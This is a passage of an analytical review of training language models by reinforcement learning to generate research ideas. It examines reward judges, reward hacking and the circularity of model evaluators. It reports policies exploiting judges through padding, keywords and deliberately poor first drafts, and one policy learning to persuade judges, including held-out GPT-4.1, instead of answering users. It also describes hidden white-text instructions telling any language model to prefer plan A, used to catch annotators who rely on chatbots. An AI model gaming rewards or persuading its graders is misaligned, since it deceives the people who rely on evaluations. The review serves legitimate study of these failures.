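Fan and colleagues claim a more general defence. They argue that because DeepInnovator's comment model plays no part in scoring, the policy can't earn reward by echoing the comments, inserting impressive keywords or padding its text.

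Using a separate model to score drafts does guard against echoing. If one model both commented and scored, it might give higher scores to drafts that appeared to follow its advice. The policy could then score well by paraphrasing the advice without making any real change. The separate scorer never sees the comments, so agreeing with them does not itself raise a draft's score.

The argument doesn't extend to keywords and padding, which work on whichever model gives the score, and DeepInnovator's scoring model still reads the policy's text directly. If the separation had blocked padding, Fan and colleagues would not have needed their character limits. The policy can also still gain by starting with a poor first draft, as explained earlier, because that exploit doesn't involve the comments.

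*DeepInnovator* compares the finished policy with other language models, which tests the whole system but doesn't isolate the effect of using separate models for the two jobs. Training a second version in which one model does both jobs would show how much the separation contributes.

### A judge with perfect precision

Salimi and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than the other groups did. They collected 177 proposals from several training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges, and seven experts decided by majority vote which ones matched their reference papers. The researchers then measured each judge's precision (how often its acceptances were right) and recall (how often it accepted a real match).

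| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Overlap of key terms | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Checklist of the method's elements | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| One call to a language model | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Imitation of a conference's novelty review | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Final system, two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

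The first row suggests a risk for MoRI, which bases 70% of its reward on embedding similarity. The comparison is indirect because MoRI uses the similarity differently and subtracts the part that comes from the problem statement.

Salimi and colleagues chose the final system for its perfect precision and call it a "foolproof gatekeeper", but that precision rests on only about 17 accepted cases, a count that can be estimated from the published results. The system was right in 78% of the 177 cases, so it made about 39 errors. All of them were missed matches, because it accepted nothing wrongly. It missed 70% of the matches, so there were about 56 matches, of which it accepted about 17.

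All 17 of the judge's acceptances were correct, which is a good result, but a judge whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still match it about once in 20 tries. Salimi and colleagues got the same outcome in all five runs of the test, which shows that the judge is consistent. Every run used the same cases, so the repeats add no evidence about other proposals.

They had also tried more than 50 prompts on these 177 cases. A judge whose acceptances were wrong 10% of the time would have about a 17% chance of making 17 acceptances without an error. Among 50 independent judges like this, about eight would look perfect by luck. This overstates the problem, because the real prompts were not independent and the researchers improved them on purpose. A fresh set of cases would still be a fairer test than the set used to choose the prompt.

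Some of the other designs show how little separates perfect precision from nearly perfect. These counts are reconstructed in the same way.

| Judge | Matches accepted | Matches missed | Accepted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 27 | 29 | 5 |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 21 | 35 | 1 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 17 | 39 | 0 |
| An earlier four-role design without its evaluator | 2 | 54 | 0 |

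The version with three analysts had a precision of 0.962, or about one mistake, and found four more matches. The last row shows that a judge can also get perfect precision by accepting almost nothing.

Precision also depends on how common matches are. They made up almost a third of the test cases but may be much rarer in training. If 5% of proposals match, as in the earlier illustration, and the final judge wrongly accepts 1% of those that don't, then out of 1,000 proposals it would accept 15 of the 50 matches and about 10 of the other 950. Around 40% of the rewards would be false. A judge with that 1% error rate would have a 30% chance of making no mistakes on the roughly 121 non-matching cases in the test. The true error rate may be lower, because the test deliberately included difficult cases.

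Salimi and colleagues accept the low recall because they consider missing a good idea less harmful than rewarding a bad one. Their argument is strong if the judge misses matches at random, because the policy then gets fewer rewards and learns more slowly, but still in the right direction. A false reward, however, can teach the policy to exploit the judge's mistakes.

A very strict judge makes exploits harder to find, but once the policy has found one, the judge's low recall makes it more rewarding relative to an honest attempt. If an honest attempt has a 5% chance of matching and the judge accepts 30% of matches, the attempt earns an average reward of 0.015. An exploit that fools the judge only one time in 20 earns an average of 0.05, more than three times as much. With the single-call judge's recall of 0.49, the honest attempt would earn about 0.025.

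### When the held-out grader is fooled too

A test like this uses a fixed set of outputs, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how judges perform in the two settings. They used GPT-OSS 120B, the model behind Salimi and colleagues' judge, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others scored directly.

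After this training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold standard on a fixed test, but as rewards they produced very different policies. Policies trained with the direct judges showed the familiar pattern: the training score rose and the gold score eventually fell. Giving the direct judges rubrics written by the gold-standard model did not solve this. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high gold scores.

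The second group had succeeded by the test that Goel and colleagues relied on. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy had learned to persuade the judge that its responses deserved high marks, instead of doing what users had asked. The same responses also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the policy, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several stronger models.

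A held-out grader therefore protects against over-optimization only if it doesn't share the training grader's weaknesses. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share many weaknesses. The small judges in this study had also learned from the gold standard's reasoning, which may have passed on its weaknesses. Goel and colleagues faced less risk, since their graders came from different companies and their main policy trained for 100 steps, compared with up to 1,200 in this study. They also had people check the final result. The finding is more worrying for Salimi and colleagues because it shows that a policy smaller than theirs can learn to fool the model they use as a judge, although their judge has a narrower task and a reference to compare against.

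In mathematics, researchers can measure the damage because correct answers exist. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, and the policy's accuracy stayed flat. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward instead, accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points in 150 steps. A smaller policy made no detectable progress with either reward, so the judge isn't always what holds a policy back. In one case, the judge accepted a fluent solution whose last line added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. An error like this is easier to miss in a fluent research plan, which has no answer key to check it against.

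### Reward models that change during training

A reward model learns from outputs that existed before the policy began training. As the policy changes, it produces outputs unlike any of those examples, and the reward model's judgements become less reliable. Several groups therefore update the reward while the policy trains.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, do this at every step. Their reward model, R2M, reads the policy's text and also its hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing that text. After each update to the policy, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and treats them as the better and the worse. It then adjusts its scoring layers to reduce:

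loss = −ln [1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))]

The gap is the difference between the two scores. Only a small part of the reward model changes, so the method takes little compute. Huang and colleagues report that it raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on a dialogue benchmark and by 6.3% in summarization.

But the labels for "better" and "worse" come from the reward model's own scores, with no new human labels. Suppose an exploit scores 2 and an honest answer scores 1. The loss is 0.31, and widening the gap from 1 to 2 reduces it to 0.13, so the update would increase the exploit's lead. The hidden states might contain information that counteracts this, and the reported gains suggest that the method often helps, but it still has no outside evidence that a high score was undeserved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from another system that reward signals a model generates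 for itself often fail, and that human preference data remain necessary. It also warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking.

Another approach is to look for the exploits and penalize them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Guerreiro, 2026), a language model reads samples of the policy's output during training and identifies undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. It writes a penalty for each, and a judge applies the penalties to every new output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The undesirable patterns also spread to most responses and to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model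 did not score. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the final results were better.

A model that checks research plans for bad habits might have caught the superfluous details, since Goel and colleagues noticed them just by reading. It would be less likely to catch a plan that costs too much, because it can only flag bad habits it recognizes.

*EvoRS* (2026) revises the whole scoring system, including how it combines separate scores, in response to what the policy writes. The paper concludes that even a comprehensive fixed reward can't stay reliable on open-ended tasks. This conclusion fits most of the evidence above for longer training runs, but it is too strong for short ones, because Goel and colleagues' fixed grader was useful for at least 100 steps.

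Anyone who revises a reward also needs a way to tell whether the revision is an improvement. *HarnessRL* (2026) starts from the observation that a higher reward doesn't show this, since a more lenient rubric would raise it too. When the system replaces a rubric criterion that the policy has been meeting without writing better answers, it rescores the same recorded answers and accepts the change only if their score falls. Separate model calls propose and approve each change. For example, if a group of plans had been earning 0.8 partly by mentioning scalability, a stricter criterion might lower their score to 0.6. The drop confirms that the new rubric gives the plans less credit, but the system still relies on a language model to judge whether they deserved the credit they lost.

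These systems were built for conversation, summaries, counselling and creative writing, and their results may not carry over to research ideas, where exploits are harder to recognize. An outside check by people would be more reliable but would take a lot of time. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts spent 225 hours comparing two models' plans for 100 goals. Repeating that comparison at ten points during training would take 2,250 hours, so a developer would probably have to use fewer goals and accept a less precise estimate of when to stop.

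## Do the trained models have better ideas?

A rising reward shows that training has changed the policy, but the policy's ideas may not be better, so developers compare them with ideas from the model it started from. Language models make most of these comparisons, because a person may need close to an hour for each pair of ideas. The result is stronger evidence when the evaluator differs more from the reward model.

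### When the evaluator shares the reward model's mistakes

Suppose a reward model overrates plans that list many experiments. Training a policy on that reward makes such plans more common. If the evaluator also overrates them, it gives the trained policy's plans higher marks whether or not they are better. The evaluation is then circular, because the evaluator shares the error that the policy learned to exploit.

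The earlier example of Goodhart's law, in which quality and the judge's random error vary equally, gives a sense of the size of this effect. In that example, a gain of 2 in the reward contained a gain of only 1 in quality. Now add an evaluator with errors of the same size, and let ρ be the correlation between its errors and the reward model's:

measured gain = gain in reward × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

| Correlation between the errors (ρ) | Gain in reward | Measured gain | Gain in quality |
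|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If an evaluator's errors are unrelated to the reward model's errors, it measures the true gain on average, even if it misjudges many individual ideas. An evaluator that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reward model measures twice the true gain.

Developers try to keep ρ low by using different models for training rewards and evaluation. Goel and colleagues trained with a Qwen grader and evaluated with GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, although these evaluators used rubrics made in the same way as the training rubrics. Fan and colleagues rewarded closeness to a reference idea, but had five language models compare ideas on novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and detail. One of the five, Qwen3-max, comes from the same family as their reward model. Salimi and colleagues replaced their GPT-OSS judge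 with Qwen 2.5 72B, which is from the same family as the policy. They chose it because its training data ended before their test papers appeared, so it could not favour ideas it had seen in training.

Tong and colleagues used a panel of language models to evaluate Scientific Thinker, the policy they trained on predicted citations. Most of its lead over the starting model appeared even when the judge used in training had learned nothing from citations. One explanation is that training on comparisons between ideas improves the policy regardless of what the judge has learned. Another is that language models rate the same kinds of ideas highly, in which case the panel and the judge share many errors.

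The policy that Liu and colleagues trained learned to persuade GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training, so a different model is not always a safe evaluator. Human judgements are a stronger check, and three of the groups collected them.

### What human experts preferred

The 25 machine-learning experts who rated Goel and colleagues' rubrics also compared the starting model's plans with the trained model's. They ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three experts judged the pair of plans for each of the 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in all.

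During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model, which would have made the human check circular too. They then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, such as one telling any language model to prefer plan A. If an annotator pasted the guidelines into a chatbot, the answers would probably show it.

| Question | Experts who chose the trained policy's plan |
|---|---|
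| Which better addresses the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough and robust investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which has the higher overall score? | 70.0% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The overall preference is far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement is modest. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. On the experts' scale, 6 meant a useful plan that is sometimes vague or mistaken, and 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

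All three experts agreed on 33 goals and chose the trained policy on 31 of them. This adds little to the 70% figure. If each expert independently chose the trained policy 70% of the time, whatever the goal, about 34 goals out of 100 would get a unanimous vote for it (0.7³) and about 3 a unanimous vote against it (0.3³). The experts therefore seem to have agreed very little on which goals the trained policy handled better, though tied scores may hide some agreement.

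These experts judged plans for goals that someone else had set, and none of the six questions is about whether the plan is new. Their verdict supports the claim that training produced better plans, which is narrower than the claim that it produced better ideas.

The other two groups did ask about novelty. Fan and colleagues recruited three researchers in each of law, education and biotechnology, subjects that were not in the training data. Each expert judged ten pairs of ideas without knowing which model had written which. One idea in each pair came from the trained model, DeepInnovator, and the other from either its starting model or GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The table shows the experts' combined choices across the three fields alongside those of the five model judges, which judged 113 test cases from the subjects used in training.

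| | Model judges, against the starting model | Experts, against the starting model | Experts, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 80.5% | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| Feasibility | 87.6% | 22 of 32 (69%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Effectiveness | 92.9% | 22 of 37 (59%) | 12 of 33 (36%) |
| Detail | 93.8% | 29 of 36 (81%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |

The experts confirm the gains in novelty and detail over the starting model. Their preference on effectiveness (whether the idea would solve the problem) is weak evidence, because 37 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly about a third of the time. The model judges' 92.9% on effectiveness may reflect the familiar subjects or a preference for detail that the experts didn't share.

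The results for single fields range from 53.3% to 100% and are even less reliable. The 100% is for feasibility in biotechnology, where experts compared 14 pairs of ideas. They called both ideas bad in six pairs, which were left out of the calculation, so the 100% comes from eight judgements. Counting those six pairs as failures to win would reduce it to 57%.

In education, DeepInnovator lost to GPT-4o in all ten decided comparisons on feasibility and all nine on effectiveness. Experts called both ideas bad in another five comparisons on feasibility and six on effectiveness. Training can therefore improve a small model considerably without making it as good as a larger one. Goel and colleagues' jury gave a similar result for machine-learning plans. The starting model's plans satisfied 25.6% of rubric items on average, the trained model's 31.4%, and GPT-5-Thinking's 46.5%.

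Salimi and colleagues asked PhD candidates for 30 open questions from their current or planned research. Open questions are a good safeguard against circularity because they have no published answers for the policy to have memorized or the evaluator to look for. Experts then scored anonymized ideas from 1 to 5.

| | Starting model | Trained to imitate 80 abstracts | Trained by reinforcement learning |
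|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 2.94 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 2.82 | 3.13 |

The paper describes the trained policy's ideas as more novel and more feasible than the alternatives, but the experts rated the starting model's ideas as more feasible. The published table has no margins of error, and with 30 questions, a difference of 0.16 in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

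### Ten attempts against one

The comparison on the open questions may also have been uneven. For each question, the trained model wrote ten ideas and then picked the one it considered most novel. Salimi and colleagues did this to match the computing time of rival systems that call a language model many times for each idea. They say the starting model received the same prompt, but not whether it also wrote ten ideas. Picking the most novel of ten ideas should raise a model's novelty score even without training.

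Their automated evaluation allows a rough correction, because it includes the trained policy both with and without the selection. Qwen 2.5 72B gave these novelty scores:

| Source of the questions | Starting model | Trained policy, one idea | Trained policy, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR papers | 3.77 | 4.14 | 4.28 |
| NeurIPS papers | 3.42 | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| Papers written by an AI system | 3.75 | 4.18 | 4.18 |

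The trained policy achieved between 73% and 100% of the gain with a single idea. If selecting the best of ten ideas had helped the starting model by similar amounts, the trained policy would still have been well ahead. Selection therefore probably explains only a small part of the experts' result too. However, that inference relies on a language model's judgments of novelty, and the experts' table includes only the best-of-ten version. Giving the starting model ten attempts would have taken little extra work and removed the doubt.

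### How closely model judges match experts

For most subjects, only language models evaluated the plans, so it matters how closely their judgments agree with people's. On the 100 machine-learning goals, the model jury's majority choice matched the experts' majority choice 69.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 for this agreement.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen anyway. Two judges who both choose the trained policy 70% of the time, without reading anything, would agree on 58% of goals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The formula is:

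kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Working backwards from the published figures, chance agreement was about 56.2%, so:

kappa = (0.692 − 0.562) ÷ (1 − 0.562) ≈ 0.297

The jury scored about 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, with a wide margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. No judge could have scored very high on this test, because the experts often disagreed with each other.

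| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5-Thinking alone agreed with the experts more closely than the jury did, because the jury included Claude, whose choices were almost unrelated to the experts'. Claude's rubric scores were also used to decide when to stop training.

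Goel and colleagues argue that the jury is noisy on single plans but useful when its judgments are averaged over many plans. This holds if the jury's errors are random, as with the evaluator with ρ = 0. But if the jurors share a preference for a certain kind of plan, averaging over more plans does not remove that bias.

Claude's own results show some sign of such a preference. Claude first graded each plan against a rubric. In a separate test without the rubric, it chose between the trained policy's plan and the starting model's plan, following instructions similar to those the experts received.

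| Subject of training and testing | Rubric items satisfied, before and after training | Claude's preference for the trained policy's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 23.2%, 30.2% | 51.8% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 24.1%, 27.9% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 38.8%, 43.5% | 28.5% |

Claude gave the trained models higher scores in all three subjects on rubrics like those used in training, but in two subjects it chose the starting model's plans over theirs about 70% of the time. The other two judges chose the trained models' plans in all three subjects, 56% to 80% of the time. They also agreed with the human experts more than Claude did, so Claude may be wrong, but the human study covered only machine learning. For medicine, the only evidence is higher scores on a test much like the reward and a preference test on which the judges disagree.

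### Is novelty bought with feasibility?

Unusual ideas are often harder to carry out than familiar ones, so a policy could gain novelty just by proposing less practical ideas. Salimi and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between novelty and feasibility, and their results mostly fit it. With one idea per question, the model evaluator's feasibility scores fell by 0.10 to 0.32 across the three sets of questions, while its novelty scores rose by 0.37 to 0.64.

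They also trained a policy with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. On the ICLR questions, novelty fell from the starting model's 3.77 to 3.56, and feasibility rose from 4.02 to 4.09. With GRPO, novelty rose and feasibility fell. So a reward for matching published ideas doesn't always increase novelty, and the training algorithm seems to matter too.

DeepInnovator is an exception to this pattern. The experts and the model judges both found its ideas more novel and more feasible than the starting model's. This is possible because a model has to trade novelty against feasibility only when it is already doing as well as it can. A vague, generic idea can be improved on both, and the starting model was weak enough that four of its ideas were incomplete and had to be dropped from the expert study. Against GPT-4o, a stronger opponent, DeepInnovator won 59% of the experts' decisions on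 novelty but only 26% on feasibility.

The rewards also differ in how they treat feasibility. Fan and colleagues told their scorer to look for practical difficulties that an idea overlooked, whereas the judge in *Debate as Reward* ignores datasets and experimental set-ups. Goel and colleagues' frozen grader checked cost and effort, but badly. Feasibility seems to suffer because the reward neglects it or measures it poorly, not because novel ideas are inevitably less feasible.

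The three groups also mean different things by feasibility. The 36.4% in the study with 25 experts concerns needless steps and complexity, which a researcher can often remove. In the DeepInnovator study, feasibility means whether anyone could carry out the idea at all, and an idea that no one could carry out has little value, however novel it is.

### Better ideas or fuller descriptions

Another explanation for the gains is that training teaches the policy to describe its ideas more fully without improving the ideas themselves. Goel and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their training may only be "eliciting" abilities the model already had.

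Several results suggest that training teaches models to include more detail. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, improved more than the others, from satisfying 4.9% of rubric items to 18.5%. The researchers attribute this to training, which taught the model to add details to plans that had been very vague. Both the experts and the model judges also preferred DeepInnovator to its starting model more often on level of detail than on any other quality. DeepInnovator is instructed to add a step-by-step workflow whenever it revises an idea.

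Imitation training on 80 abstracts raised the experts' novelty score by 0.28, almost half of the 0.60 gained by reinforcement learning. A model can't learn much machine learning from 80 abstracts, but it can learn how such abstracts are written, so part of what the experts rated as novelty may have been style.

Style explains the other gains less convincingly. Imitation raised effectiveness by only 0.01, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.45, although the ten attempts may account for some of this. In the study with 25 experts, plans had the same 750-word limit before and after training. The starting model already kept to the required format more than 99% of the time, and its prompt told it to explain how and why it would do each step. The experts found the trained model's plans sounder but slightly less clear, whereas they should have found them clearer if training had only made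 the writing more explicit.

The experts described a change in the plans' content. They noted that the trained policy's plans often included more rigorous tests of things the goal only implied, while the starting model's plans were simpler but often vague, or broke a stated constraint. A plan with more tests meets more requirements and takes more work, which matches the high and low scores in the experts' table. Such a plan is more complete, though its central idea may be the same.

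Two controls would help to separate the explanations. In the first, another language model would rewrite both ideas in the same format and at the same length before anyone judged them, much as *TIGER* does during training. This would remove differences in style but not all differences in detail, because a model that fills a gap in a method adds an idea of its own.

The second control would give the starting model many attempts. GRPO can only reinforce ideas that the policy has already written, so some of its effect must come from making the model's better ideas more frequent. Suppose the starting model writes a good idea one time in ten and the trained policy one time in two. Ten attempts by the starting model would then include at least one good idea about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the starting model's best ideas were as good as the trained policy's, training would have changed how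 often good ideas appear but not which ideas the model can produce. Training would still help a researcher, who would otherwise have to find the good idea among nine others.

### A blind trial of the ideas

All the judgements above are of ideas that nobody had carried out. In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, reviewers rated a language model's ideas lower after researchers had carried them out. The trained policies improved most on the kind of initial rating that fell in that study.

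A trial could test this directly. The starting model and the trained policy would each supply one idea for each open question, chosen in the same way, and a third model would put both ideas into the same format. Researchers would carry out the ideas under the rules of that study, without knowing which model produced them. Other experts, also unaware of the source, would then compare the two finished projects for each question, using a measure of success fixed in advance. Ideas that proved impossible to carry out would count as failures, because excluding them would hide feasibility problems that the trial should detect.

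The hours of work required depend on how large a difference the trial has to detect. If the trained policy's idea really wins 70% of the time, about 47 pairs of projects would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 103 hours per project, as in that study, this would take about 9,700 hours. If it wins only 60% of the time, the trial would need about 194 pairs and 40,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work for one person. Adding the starting model's best idea out of ten as a third arm would increase the hours by half, but it would show whether training had done more than make good ideas more frequent.

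A version of the trial in software research would be cheaper. The automated executor that Si, Yang and colleagues built could run 194 pairs of 25-minute experiments in about 1,300 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of what their pre-training run may have used. Their policy improved its average result but not its best, and an average alone would not distinguish a policy with better ideas from one with safer ideas. A trial should therefore report how many ideas ran, how well the successful ones did and how good the best was.
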